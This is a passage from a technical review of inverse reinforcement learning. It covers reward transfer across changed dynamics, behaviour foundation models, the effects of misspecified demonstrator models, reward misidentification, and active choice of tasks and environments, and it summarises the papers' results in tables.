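Here z_d is the average dynamics code of demonstrators who had the same dynamics, whatever their goal, and z_g is the average goal code of demonstrators who had the same goal, whatever their dynamics. No code is longer than 1, so each similarity lies between −1 and 1. The swimmer's reward is high when it moves both like experts with the same working joint and like experts who swim forwards.

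For this to work, the dynamics code must not depend on the goal, and vice versa. Training therefore pulls together the dynamics codes of demonstrated states that have the same dynamics but different goals, and pushes apart those with different dynamics. The goal encoder learns the same way, with dynamics and goals swapped. Another term in the training objective separates the demonstrators' codes from those of the learner's policy, which then improves by moving towards the demonstrators.

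The comparisons also take account of how far the behaviour has progressed, so that an ant that is just starting to move doesn't have to resemble one at full speed. Each state is labelled with one of 20 phases, and the averages z_d and z_g are computed separately for each phase. Gui and colleagues wrote the labelling rules by hand, with different rules for different bodies, using joint positions, speeds and elapsed time. The learner also receives labels for the dynamics and the goal. In a separate test, a clustering method recovered 95.6% of the dynamics labels, but it was given the number of kinds of dynamics and could try random actions in each. There is no corresponding method for the phase labels.

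The learner receives a random fifth of the states from one demonstration of the new combination, with phase labels but without actions. The table compares ConTraIRL with TraIRL and two imitation methods, SFM and PCIL, that received the same data and labels. SFM matches the features that the demonstrator is likely to encounter in future, and PCIL learns a single code that separates the demonstrator from the learner. The first four columns give the return as a fraction of the expert's. The last gives a robot arm's success rate at feeding a person, giving them a drink or scratching an itch without hitting a pillar, in new combinations of task and pillar position.

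| Method | Ant | Half-Cheetah | Walker | Swimmer | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraIRL | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 4% |
| SFM | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 31% |
| PCIL | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 25% |
| ConTraIRL | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 62% |

When only the dynamics changed, TraIRL did as well as ConTraIRL, with scores between 0.96 and 0.98, so TraIRL's low scores in the table come from the changing goals. Separating the two codes matters within ConTraIRL, whose score on the ant fell from 0.93 to 0.27 with a single encoder. But PCIL also uses a single encoder and scored 0.89, so separation isn't the only way to do well on these four bodies. The evidence for separation is stronger on the robot arm, where ConTraIRL succeeded twice as often as the next best method.

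The scattered states from the new combination are essential. On the Half-Cheetah, halving their number lowered ConTraIRL's score from 0.95 to 0.53, keeping a quarter lowered it to 0.27, and removing them all lowered it to 0.04. Even when the goal and the dynamics are each familiar, combining them can lead the robot into states that no earlier demonstrator visited, and the learner has no basis for scoring those states.

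These experiments also don't test whether the finished reward can train a policy from scratch. ConTraIRL trains the policy for the new combination at the same time as the encoders, so the reward keeps changing to suit the policy. One training run took 26 hours for the ant and 38 hours for the robot arm on a desktop computer.

### Pretraining for any reward

Researchers can also train a model in one environment without a specific task, and look for the reward afterwards. Such a model, called a *behaviour foundation model*, can produce a policy for a new reward without further training. In *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models*, Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024) used one to turn a single demonstration into a policy within seconds.

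The model predicts where the agent will spend its time. For a given policy, the *successor measure* M(s, a, s′) is the discounted time that the agent will spend in state s′ after taking action a in state s. It depends on the dynamics and the policy but not on the reward. The long-run value of an action is then

Q(s, a) = ∑ M(s, a, s′) r(s′)

where the sum runs over all states s′. There are far too many pairs of states to store M directly, so two networks approximate it. The forward network F and the backward network B each output a list of numbers, and

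M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) × ρ(s′)

where ρ(s′) is how common s′ is in the training data and z is a code for the policy. Substituting this into the formula for Q gives

Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z) · z, with z = E[ r(s) B(s) ]

The average is over the training data. So z also encodes the reward, and the policy for that reward picks the action with the highest F · z. Pretraining uses recordings of exploratory movement, without rewards or demonstrations, and trains the networks to handle many values of z.

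To get z from a demonstration, Pirotta and colleagues give each state a reward equal to its frequency in the demonstration divided by its frequency in the training data. The training frequencies cancel, so z is the average of B over the states the demonstrator visited, which can be computed without any learning.

In the two-room example, suppose B is (1, 0) for room L and (0, 1) for room R, and the exploratory recordings reach both rooms equally often. Pretraining then gives F = (2, 0) for "left" and F = (0, 2) for "right". A demonstration that goes left has z = (1, 0), so "left" is worth 2 and "right" is worth 0.

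This reward gives value to every state the demonstrator passed through, whether or not it was part of the aim. In the mug task, it would reward the whole path, though it would reward the target most if the mug stayed there for much of the recording. Pirotta and colleagues also tried a version closer to IRL. It searches for the z whose policy makes the demonstrated actions most probable. Each z represents a reward, so this is a search for the reward that best explains those actions.

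They tested both versions with a single demonstration on 21 tasks, which involved a maze and three simulated walking or running bodies. The scores are percentages of the expert's return.

| Method | Score | Time to produce a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 30.9% | 3 h 14 min |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward for matching the demonstration | 70.0% | 7 h 3 min |
| Forward-backward model, average of B | 68.8% | under 5 s |
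| Forward-backward model, best match to actions | 68.2% | 1 min |

The pretrained model therefore did about as well as the best conventional method in a tiny fraction of the time, not counting pretraining. A third version, which kept changing z so that the agent aimed for the state ten steps ahead in the demonstration, scored 76.6%. This version only retraces the recorded path, though, and produces no reward or policy that can be reused.

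Pirotta and colleagues point out that flaws in the pretrained model can keep performance below the optimum even with unlimited demonstrations. For example, if B gives two states the same numbers, no code can make the agent prefer one of them. *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (2024) notes that the original design had worked only on toy problems and fairly simple locomotion, and proposes a more flexible version of the networks. In 2025, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues extended the approach to a simulated humanoid, using motion-capture recordings as part of the training data. Their model, Meta Motivo, can follow a recorded motion, reach a goal or pursue a given reward, and performs about as well as methods trained for each task. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) mentions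 earlier work that specified tasks for these models through language and video instead of demonstrations.

### When the pretrained dynamics are out of date

If somebody swaps what the two actions do in the two-room example, the inferred reward is still correct, because it favours being in L. But the forward network learned before the swap where each action leads, so it still gives F = (2, 0) for "left", and the agent chooses "left" and ends up in R. Someone could train a new policy on the inferred reward, as in the usual retraining test, but that loses the speed that makes the model attractive.

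Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar (2026), in *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins*, try to keep the speed by choosing the code z more cautiously. The standard method they compare against picks the z whose policy best matches the demonstrator's actions on average over the demonstrated states. Their method allows for the possibility that changed dynamics will make the agent spend more time in states where the match is poor.

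Suppose one code's policy matches the demonstrator perfectly in 90% of the demonstrated states and has an error of 1 in the rest, while another code's policy has an error of 0.15 everywhere. The standard method picks the first policy because its average error is only 0.1. If a change in dynamics could shift a further 20% of the agent's time into the states where the first policy has an error of 1, that policy's average error would rise to 0.3, while the second's would stay at 0.15. The cautious method therefore picks the second policy.

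Agrawal and colleagues changed gravity, body mass, joint friction, ground softness, motor strength and other properties for three simulated bodies. As the changes grew, the cautious versions increasingly outperformed the standard one. The cautious versions took 5 to 10 minutes per task, compared with 1 minute for the standard version and more than 5 hours for robust methods that learn each task separately. The pretrained model generated the learner's four demonstrations of each task. The learner was therefore looking for a policy that the model could already produce, which is easier than matching human demonstrators would be.

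Their method also assumes that the demonstrator's action in each state is still right after the change. That may be a reasonable approximation for a somewhat heavier robot, but it is wrong in the swapped rooms, where the cautious learner would still go left. The method makes copied behaviour more robust without working out which actions would earn the most reward under the new dynamics.

*Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025) instead adds a network that estimates the current dynamics. According to Agrawal and colleagues, this requires pretraining data from many dynamics, which can be expensive or impossible to collect for a real robot.

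### The change that each approach can't handle

| Approach | What the new task must share with earlier training | Demonstrations of the new task in the main tests | Change it can't handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong IRL | Reward components | 32 or 256 | A preference that no combination of components expresses |
| TraIRL | The goal | None | A new goal, or a body that produces unfamiliar abstract states |
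| ConTraIRL | The goal and the dynamics, but not their combination | A fifth of the states from one | A goal or dynamics that no earlier demonstration included |
| Forward-backward model | The dynamics | One | New dynamics |

TraIRL is suited to changes in dynamics, and the forward-backward model to changes in goal. If the mug has to reach the old target on a more slippery table, TraIRL can reuse its reward, but the forward-backward model predicts that the mug will slide as it did before. If the target moves and the table stays the same, the forward-backward model needs only one demonstration with the new target, while TraIRL still rewards reaching the old one.

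TraIRL, ConTraIRL and the forward-backward model don't cover a new target on a table more slippery than any in training. Lifelong IRL could in principle infer a reward for this case, if its components can express the new target and the learner has a model of how the mug slides on that table. Mendez and colleagues didn't test such a case.

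## What happens when the assumptions about the demonstrator or the tasks are wrong?

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. An IRL learner that wrongly assumes the student planned well has to conclude that the student wanted to lose sleep over the deadline and then miss it. To infer the student's real aim, the learner needs to know that people underestimate how long work takes.

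### The same behaviour with the opposite reward

A learner could try to infer the demonstrator's aims and failings together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why this is hard. They divide a demonstrator into a reward R and a *planner* p, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the demonstrator's biases and mistakes. The learner observes only the resulting policy, p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

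Any reward can explain the policy, because some planner would produce that policy from it. The most troubling explanation is the opposite of the true one. Suppose the demonstrator in the two-room example values L at 1 more than R and usually picks the better option, going left 73% of the time. Someone who values R at 1 more than L, but usually picks the worse option with the same odds, also goes left 73% of the time. To help the demonstrator, a robot needs to know which room they prefer, and the policy alone doesn't show this.

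Demonstrations from a second environment can remove the ambiguity from potential shaping, but they can't remove this one. If we swap what the actions do, "right" leads to L, so both people choose "right" 73% of the time. Earlier tasks don't help either, because the learner would predict the same demonstrations if it reversed the sign of every reward in the family and assumed that everyone chooses badly.

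*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post that follows up the paper, compares this to two physical theories that make identical predictions. Anyone who only wants predictions can use either theory, but the choice between rewards matters because a robot that pursues R does the opposite of one that pursues −R.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Preferring the simplest explanation gives the learner little reason to rule out the person who reliably picks the worse option, even though such a person seems far-fetched. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. Turning the true pair into its opposite takes only two minus signs, one for the reward and one inside the planner, so the two explanations are about equally simple.

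Some useless explanations are probably simpler than the true one. For example, the reward could be zero, with a planner that ignores it and always produces the observed policy. Or the reward could be 1 for whatever the demonstrator does, with a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward. A program for either needs little more than a description of the policy. No explanation can be much shorter than that, because every explanation must produce the policy when its planner is applied to its reward.

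A realistic explanation needs more information, because it has to account for human biases and the size of each one's effect. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would also have to settle what counts as a bias, which people from different cultures disagree about. This part of the argument is informal, and Armstrong and Mindermann present its conclusion as a conjecture.

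Other measures of simplicity have problems too. Counting a program's running time doesn't rule out the planner that ignores the reward, because it runs about as fast as the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward doesn't help, because in each useless explanation one of the two is trivial. Requiring the planner and reward to be equally complex excludes those explanations, but a learner can build others that split the complexity evenly. The choice of programming language also matters, since a contrived language could give the true explanation a very short description. None of these measures distinguishes the true explanation from its opposite unless it counts a minus sign as a significant increase in complexity.

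Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about rewards or planners that it can't get from observation. People must share some of these, because they often agree about what others want. Methods such as PEMIRL make one such assumption, that the demonstrator follows a maximum-entropy policy. This rules out the opposite reward from the start, but the demonstrations can't show that the assumption is correct.

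Looking inside the demonstrator might provide other evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and expect to lose because he seems so confident. She makes the same call in both cases, but a program that computes the odds from the cards would differ internally from one that uses Bob's behaviour. To use this evidence with a real person, an observer would first have to know what the signals in that person's brain mean.

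### Learning the biases from tasks with known rewards

Shah and colleagues tested two ways of adding just enough assumptions to infer rewards. In the first, the learner is given the rewards for some tasks, learns a model of how the demonstrator plans, and uses that model to infer the rewards in other tasks. In the second, the learner is given no rewards but assumes the demonstrator is close to optimal. It trains the planning model on simulated optimal behaviour, then adjusts the model and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations. Both methods assume the demonstrator plans the same way in every task.

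The tests used 14 × 14 grids in which seven squares had rewards or penalties. Shah and colleagues simulated an optimal demonstrator and five biased ones. Two of the biased ones gave too much weight to nearby rewards, one planned only a few steps ahead, one was overconfident about where its moves would lead, and one was underconfident. Each of the six also had a noisy version that chose better actions more often than worse ones. The table shows the average results for the six original demonstrators and for the six noisy ones, as percentages of the highest possible reward.

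| What the learner did | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed an optimal demonstrator | 87% | 47% |
| Assumed a noisy but unbiased demonstrator | 75% | 85% |
| Learned the planner from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Learned planner and rewards together, starting near optimal | 87% | 86% |
| Assumed an optimal demonstrator, with an exact planner | 96% | 48% |

The first four rows all use a neural network that only approximates planning. In these rows, learning the planner was the safest choice, because each fixed assumption failed on one set of demonstrators. But when the demonstrators weren't noisy, an exact planner that wrongly assumed they were optimal did better than either learning method. Shah and colleagues suggest this is because a biased demonstrator often reaches the best square eventually, and the learner then only needs to identify that square. Noise did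 much more damage than bias when the learner assumed there was no noise.

Another version of the second method, which didn't start near optimal, inferred rewards that earned only 2.6% of the maximum, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would suggest. Yet when Shah and colleagues moved the walls, this version predicted 72.4% of the optimal demonstrator's moves, compared with 63.6% for the version that started near optimal. A learner can therefore predict behaviour better in a new environment even if the reward it infers is almost useless as a goal.

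Learning the demonstrator's planner beforehand helps when there is only one demonstration of a new task, because only the reward is then left to infer. But this requires earlier tasks with known rewards, which are hard to get. Shah and colleagues used 7,000 such tasks, all simulated. They also warn that people may use different shortcuts in different tasks, so a planner learned in one setting may not fit another.

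### Which errors are harmless

No model of people will be exact, so it matters how much a slightly wrong one distorts the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the standard demonstrator models tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, extended this to the size of the resulting error in the reward, which they again measure with the STARC distance.

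For a maximum-entropy model, an error is harmless exactly when the real demonstrator behaves as the model would for a reward close to the true one. Misjudging the demonstrator's randomness meets this condition. If the demonstrator in the two-room example is twice as reliable as the learner assumes, they go left 88% of the time, and the learner infers that L is worth 2 more than R instead of 1 more. L is still worth more than R, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

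Villin and colleagues reach the same conclusion, provided that the rescaled reward stays within the range the learner considers. They also find that if the person is slightly mistaken about the goal, the inferred reward transfers about as well as the one the person was actually following.

However, this result covers only a single level of randomness for the whole reward. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature of the reward its own level, because people may attend to some features and neglect others. Suppose a driver cares equally about speed and following distance, but their choices reflect following distance only a tenth as strongly. A learner that assumes equal attention will infer a weight for following distance ten times too small, and this error can change which policy is best under the inferred reward.

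The result also assumes that the learner knows the demonstrator's whole policy. The assumed level of randomness in that policy determines how much a single demonstration should count. In the example with ten possible spots for the mug, five pushes made the learner 94% sure of the right one. If the demonstrator were half as reliable as assumed, the learner should be only about 58% sure.

### Small errors that can do a lot of damage

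A learner also has to assume how much the demonstrator discounts future rewards, and estimates of this for people vary widely. If someone with a discount factor of 0.9 is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and a larger reward ten steps later, the later reward must be worth 2.87. A learner that assumes a factor of 0.89 infers 3.21, which is 12% too high.

That error is modest, but Skalse and Abate prove that it can be much larger for other rewards. However close the two discount factors are, the inferred reward can be as far from the true one as a constant reward would be (a STARC distance of about 0.5), unless actions have no effect in the environment. They prove the same for wrong dynamics, even if the error affects only one action in one state. Both proofs use the constructions behind their transfer theorems, in which large rewards cancel under one set of conditions but not under another.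 Here, the inferred reward can be wrong even if the environment never changes, because the learner misinterprets the demonstrations.

A third theorem concerns small errors in the learner's estimate of the policy, which are unavoidable when it works from recordings. If L is worth 0.004 more than R, the demonstrator goes left 50.1% of the time. A learner that estimates 49.9% infers the opposite preference. Acting on this mistake loses only 0.004 of reward. Setting a minimum reward size would exclude this case but wouldn't solve the problem, because a large reward can also have almost no effect on behaviour if nearly all of it is potential shaping.

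State-only rewards exclude many of these constructions, but they don't protect against a large error about the dynamics. If the learner's model wrongly has "left" leading to R, it will infer that someone who goes left to reach L prefers R. PEMIRL avoids this mistake by training in the real environment. But the demonstrator could still be wrong about what the actions do, and PEMIRL would treat that mistake as a preference.

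### When a better model of people gives a better reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) also begin *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* with a negative theorem. For any recorded data in an environment with continuous actions, they construct a demonstrator who is almost identical to the learner's model but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. This demonstrator differs from the model only in the probabilities of the exact actions recorded. They consider such a person unlikely, because people who are biased towards one action are usually biased towards similar ones too.

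Their positive theorem excludes such cases with two conditions. The data must have a unique best-fitting reward under the correct model. The logarithm of each action's probability must also curve downwards as the reward parameters θ change, by at least some amount c. This means that once raising a parameter has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. For example, if a higher reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, an even higher one can't reverse that. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most

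(2/c) × KL(real policy ‖ assumed policy)

where KL is the divergence between the two policies, averaged over the states that the demonstrator visits. In the two-room example, suppose L is worth 1 more than R and the learner only considers differences between −2 and 2. If the demonstrator goes left 70% of the time instead of the 73% that the model predicts, the divergence is about 0.0024. The theorem limits the squared error to about 0.05. With unlimited data the learner would infer a difference of 0.85, for an actual squared error of about 0.02.

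Hong and colleagues also prove that the divergence grows at most in proportion to an error in the discount factor or the dynamics, but their bounds can be very loose. With two actions, rewards no larger than 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the bound is about 3.6, more than a thousand times the divergence in the two-room example.

The two papers are consistent. Skalse and Abate's harmful rewards depend on changes that leave behaviour the same under one set of conditions. Hong and colleagues' first condition rules out this ambiguity by requiring a unique reward. Their second condition also rules it out, because the action probabilities don't change along a direction of pure shaping, so c is zero. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems don't have a unique reward, and that squared distance between parameters is a poor guide to how rewards rank policies. A single demonstration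 also fails the first condition in the two rooms, where even the correct model gives no finite estimate of the difference.

In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the reward contained only one unknown number. In three gridworlds, this number was the value of a goal that the demonstrator could reach only by passing lava. There was also a less valuable stopping place nearby. Each move had a 30% chance of going in a different direction from the one chosen. Simulated demonstrators either underestimated this chance or cared too little about the future. As these biases grew, the error in the inferred reward increased gradually.

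Hong and colleagues then used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position. Ten people played, and many failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. A learner that assumed near-optimal play therefore misjudged where the pad was. They built a model of the players by cloning their pooled behaviour, and gradually mixed it into the learner's assumptions. The closer the assumptions came to how people really played, the smaller the error in the inferred position. These results from real people are encouraging, although one number is much easier to infer than a reward for every state.

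Two studies from 2026 look at other ways the demonstrator model can be wrong. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) considers information that the demonstrator had but the recording lacks. A doctor who sees that a patient looks pale may choose a treatment that seems wrong from the medical record alone, and standard IRL may then infer a misleading reward. The method searches for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the demonstrator's actions optimal.

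*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) replaces the model of how people choose with a limit on how much reward each demonstrator loses, and keeps every reward consistent with those limits. Suppose someone in the two-room example goes left 73% of the time and loses at most 0.27 compared with always choosing the better room. L could be worth up to 1 more than R, or R could be worth up to 0.37 more than L. Adding a second person who goes left 95% of the time and loses at most 0.05 lowers the most R could be worth over L to about 0.05. The method doesn't need to know why people make mistakes, but someone has to supply the limits, and a limit that is too low can exclude the true reward.

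### A new task outside the family

Meta-training adds an assumption about the tasks. Xu and colleagues assume that a new task comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones. So does *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

A learner whose prior rules out the true reward can never infer it, and even one whose prior allows every reward can stay wrong for a long time. Suppose that in earlier tasks L was worth 1 more than R on average, with a standard deviation of 0.32. A new person values R at 1 more than L, about six standard deviations from that average, and goes right in the only demonstration. The learner's estimate of L's advantage falls from 1 to 0.93, and it remains more than 99% sure that L is better. It would typically need about 43 demonstrations from this person before its estimate favoured R.

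This confidence would be justified if the new person did belong to the family. Nearly everyone in the family prefers L, and those who do still go right about 27% of the time, so one step to the right is weak evidence that the person is unusual. The prior that makes a single demonstration from a family member informative also makes the learner ignore a demonstration from an outsider.

A longer demonstration can suggest that none of the learner's candidate rewards is right, for instance if someone pushes the mug in a direction that doesn't lead to any familiar spot. But Bayes' rule rescales the candidates' probabilities to add up to 1 even when every candidate explains the demonstration badly. The learner would detect this only if it also checked how probable the demonstration was before rescaling. PEMIRL's inference network outputs a context for any demonstration, and its training never includes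 a demonstration for which every context is wrong.

The person giving the demonstration can also differ from the demonstrators in the training data. PEMIRL learned mostly from demonstrations by programs, but a person might hesitate, correct a mistake or take a detour, and the network has had no chance to learn that these actions are unrelated to the goal.

There is little direct evidence on how often meta-learned rewards fail in this way. MandRIL did no worse in unseen houses than in familiar ones, but the new tasks still involved going somewhere or moving something, so only the surroundings were unfamiliar. Yu and colleagues didn't test PEMIRL on a different kind of goal either. The closest measurement comes from Gui and Doshi. Their reward for feeding a person did badly when they reused it for scratching an itch, but their method keeps the reward fixed instead of adapting it.

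### A reward attached to the wrong feature

The learner may attach the reward to the wrong thing even when the task belongs to the family and the demonstrator behaves as assumed. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives an example from the game CoinRun, in which the coin is always on the right during training. Programs trained on the game can learn to run right instead of getting the coin. A learner that infers a reward from recordings of such games has the same problem, because both goals are consistent with the recordings.

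In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) measured how serious this can be. They inferred rewards from comparisons, not demonstrations. Each comparison was a pair of recordings with the better one labeled, and they assumed that the odds of preferring a recording grow exponentially with its advantage in return. The labels came from the true reward in simulation. For each of three robot tasks, they inferred rewards from more than 52,000 comparisons and then trained policies on those rewards.

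| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the inferred reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The inferred rewards predicted new comparisons well but produced poor behaviour. Each inferred reward gave its own policy a higher score than it gave the policy trained on the true reward, so failed policy training wasn't the cause. In the feeding task, most recordings showed the spoon approaching the mouth from the front. The inferred reward rose as the signed difference between spoon and mouth fell, when it should have risen as the distance fell. At 10 cm in front of the mouth, both measures are 10 cm. At 10 cm behind it, the distance is still 10 cm but the signed difference is −10 cm, so the robot increased its reward by moving the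 spoon towards the back of the person's head.

In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. Its behaviour improved greatly when Tien and colleagues removed irrelevant inputs such as joint angles and joint speeds, and the more of these inputs they left in, the worse it behaved. Removing them also slightly improved accuracy on new comparisons, so the data contained some evidence against using them. In general, though, accuracy did not predict behaviour well, and in some tests behaviour got worse as accuracy improved.

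The same cause applies to demonstrations, although the success rates don't. If two features vary together in every recording, the learner can't determine which one matters, and training a policy on the reward may lead the policy to states where the features differ. One successful demonstration usually contains much less variation than thousands of good and bad recordings. Making the reward depend only on the state doesn't help, because the signed difference and the distance already do. Gui and Doshi's results suggest that this problem also occurs with demonstrations. The reward they inferred from a cheetah with one disabled leg failed on a cheetah with a different disabled leg, possibly because it favoured the joint positions of one gait.

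Tien and colleagues finished learning the reward before they trained a policy on it. Adversarial IRL methods such as AIRL and PEMIRL have a partial defence because they train the two together. If an AIRL or PEMIRL policy moved the spoon behind the person's head, the discriminator could learn that demonstrators don't do this and lower the reward there. This correction works only for situations that arise during training. In CoinRun, for example, a policy that runs right can't be distinguished from one that goes to the coin unless somebody moves the coin during training.

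Earlier tasks can distinguish the two goals if the coin's position varies among them. But if the coin is always on the right, adding more such tasks doesn't help the learner tell the goals apart, because running right also gets the coin in every one.

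## What can a learner do about the ambiguity that remains?

A learner can remove some of the ambiguity in the reward by asking for more demonstrations, such as a game of CoinRun with the coin on the left. If nobody can provide them, the learner still has to act, so it needs a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit the demonstration it has.

### Measuring a preference with known bonuses

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner that acts for the same person in many tasks. Each task has a known reward R, such as points for parking a car. The person also has a reward θ, unknown to the learner, that depends only on the state and stays the same in every task. A driver's θ might include courtesy, so that parking neatly but blocking in the neighbours scores badly. The person behaves optimally for θ + R.

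If the learner can choose the tasks, it can measure θ by varying R. Amin and colleagues construct an environment where the person can either stay in a state s or move to a reference state where both rewards are zero. If the person stays, θ(s) + R(s) must be at least zero, and if they leave, it must be at most zero.

Suppose θ(s) is 0.3, and the learner knows only that it lies between −1 and 1. With R(s) = 0, the person stays, so θ(s) is at least 0. With R(s) = −0.5, the person leaves, so θ(s) is at most 0.5. With R(s) = −0.25, the person stays, so θ(s) is between 0.25 and 0.5. Each demonstration halves the range, and after ten it is about 0.002 wide.

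The learner can therefore use the known bonuses to infer how strong a preference is, even from a perfectly optimal demonstrator, by finding the bonus at which the demonstrator switches choices.

The number of demonstrations doesn't grow with the number of states, because Amin and colleagues assume that each demonstration shows the person's choice in every state. In this environment, a recording would show the choice in only one state, so with 100 states, halving every range ten times would take about 1,000 recordings.

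### When someone else chooses the tasks

A learner with no control over its tasks may never find θ. If the same task comes up every day, the learner learns nothing more after the first demonstration, but it doesn't need to because it can copy that demonstration. Amin and colleagues therefore limit the number of mistakes instead, counting a task as a mistake if the learner's policy falls short of the best one by more than ε. After each mistake, the person demonstrates what they would have done.

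The learner keeps an ellipsoid that contains every θ it still considers possible, and acts as if the centre were correct. A demonstration after a mistake rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the learner draws the smallest new ellipsoid around the other half. If θ has d unknown parameters, each between −1 and 1, the learner makes at most

2d(d + 1) log(4√d / ε)

mistakes, however unhelpful the choice of tasks. With two parameters and ε = 0.1, that is 48. Amin and colleagues also prove that in the worst case every method makes a number of mistakes that grows at least in proportion to d log(1/ε).

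The problem is harder when each demonstration is a single recording. If the person restarts the task, they may never reach the state where the learner went wrong, so Amin and colleagues have them start from that state. The learner also waits for a batch of mistakes before it updates the ellipsoid, because one recording may reflect luck. The bound on the number of mistakes then also grows with 1/ε².

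This approach needs a person who can watch the learner in each new task and correct it. It doesn't prevent the first mistake in a changed environment, which a robust reward is supposed to prevent.

### Which environment to ask for next

Villin and colleagues look for a reward that works before anyone corrects the learner. In each round, the learner chooses an environment from a fixed list and receives demonstrations there. This suits a robotics laboratory that can easily change an object's mass or friction but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. The demonstrator follows a maximum-entropy policy for the same reward in every round, and the reward is a sum of known features with unknown weights θ.

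To decide which environment would be most informative, the learner calculates the curvature of the optimal value,

H_P(θ) = ∇² V*_P(θ)

where V*_P(θ) is the highest value anyone can achieve in environment P with weights θ, including the bonus for randomness. The first derivative of V* is the average amount of each feature that the demonstrator collects. The second derivative therefore measures how much those amounts change when the weights change.

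In the two-room example, let a be the weight for being in L and b the weight for going left. Before the swap, going left gives a reward of a + b and going right gives 0, so V* = log(e^(a+b) + 1). Only the sum a + b affects behaviour. If a rises by 1 and b falls by 1, nothing changes, so the curvature in that direction is zero. After the swap, going right gives a and going left gives b, so V* = log(e^a + e^b) and only the difference a − b affects behaviour.

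The directions in which an environment has some curvature form its *identifiable subspace*. Here each environment's subspace is a line, and the two lines together span every combination of a and b. If the true weights are a = 1 and b = 0, the curvature along each line is 0.39.

The learner adds up the curvature from all the rounds so far and compares the total with the curvature another round would add. The *information gain* of an environment is the largest ratio, in any direction, of the added curvature to the total so far. If the learner has seen ten demonstrations in the original environment and one in the swapped one, the gain is 0.1 for the original and 1 for the swapped, so it asks for another demonstration in the swapped environment.

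Villin and colleagues prove that the suboptimality of the inferred reward in an environment is at most the environment's information gain times a factor that is the same for all environments. The guarantee is therefore weakest in the environment where the learner has the most left to learn.

However, the curvature depends on the true weights. If the learner wrongly estimated a as 10, it would predict that the demonstrator goes left almost every time before the swap. It would then calculate a curvature of about 0.0001 instead of 0.39 and reject a useful environment. Villin and colleagues therefore begin with a *warm-up phase*, in which the learner goes through the list in turn until its estimate of the weights is good enough. In the *active phase*, it then always picks the environment with the largest estimated gain.

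### An error that shrinks and an error that doesn't

If the warm-up takes no more than half of the rounds, the largest suboptimality over the listed environments is at most proportional to

d⋆ × d_U / N

apart from logarithmic factors. N is the total number of demonstrations, and d_U is the number of independent directions that the listed environments can identify together. The other factor, d⋆, also grows with d_U and is larger when the outcomes of actions are noisy. Doubling the number of demonstrations roughly halves the bound.

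A longer list lengthens the warm-up but doesn't slow later progress. If the learner kept cycling through the list instead of actively choosing environments, the guarantee would contain the number of environments in place of d_U. Active choice therefore has the better guarantee when the list has more than d_U environments, for instance because many are redundant.

In an environment outside the list, the bound has a second error term that doesn't depend on N and that only a different list can reduce. It is proportional to g⊥(P) × B², where B is the largest size the weights can have and g⊥(P) measures how strongly behaviour in the new environment depends on directions that no listed environment identifies. For example, if the list contains only the original two rooms, the learner can never find out a − b, but the best action after the swap depends on that difference.

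### Tests in 1,000 new environments

Villin and colleagues tested the method in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The learner had a list of ten environments and received one 100-step demonstration per round for 100 rounds, a third of which were reserved for the warm-up. They measured suboptimality in 1,000 environments new to the learner. The table gives the largest suboptimality among the 1,000, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs. In the "uniformly diverse" lists, all the environments differed from each other to a similar degree, while in the "unevenly diverse" lists some were much more alike than others.

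| Method | Uniformly diverse list | Unevenly diverse list |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice without warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier environment-design method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Cycling through the list | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one fixed environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
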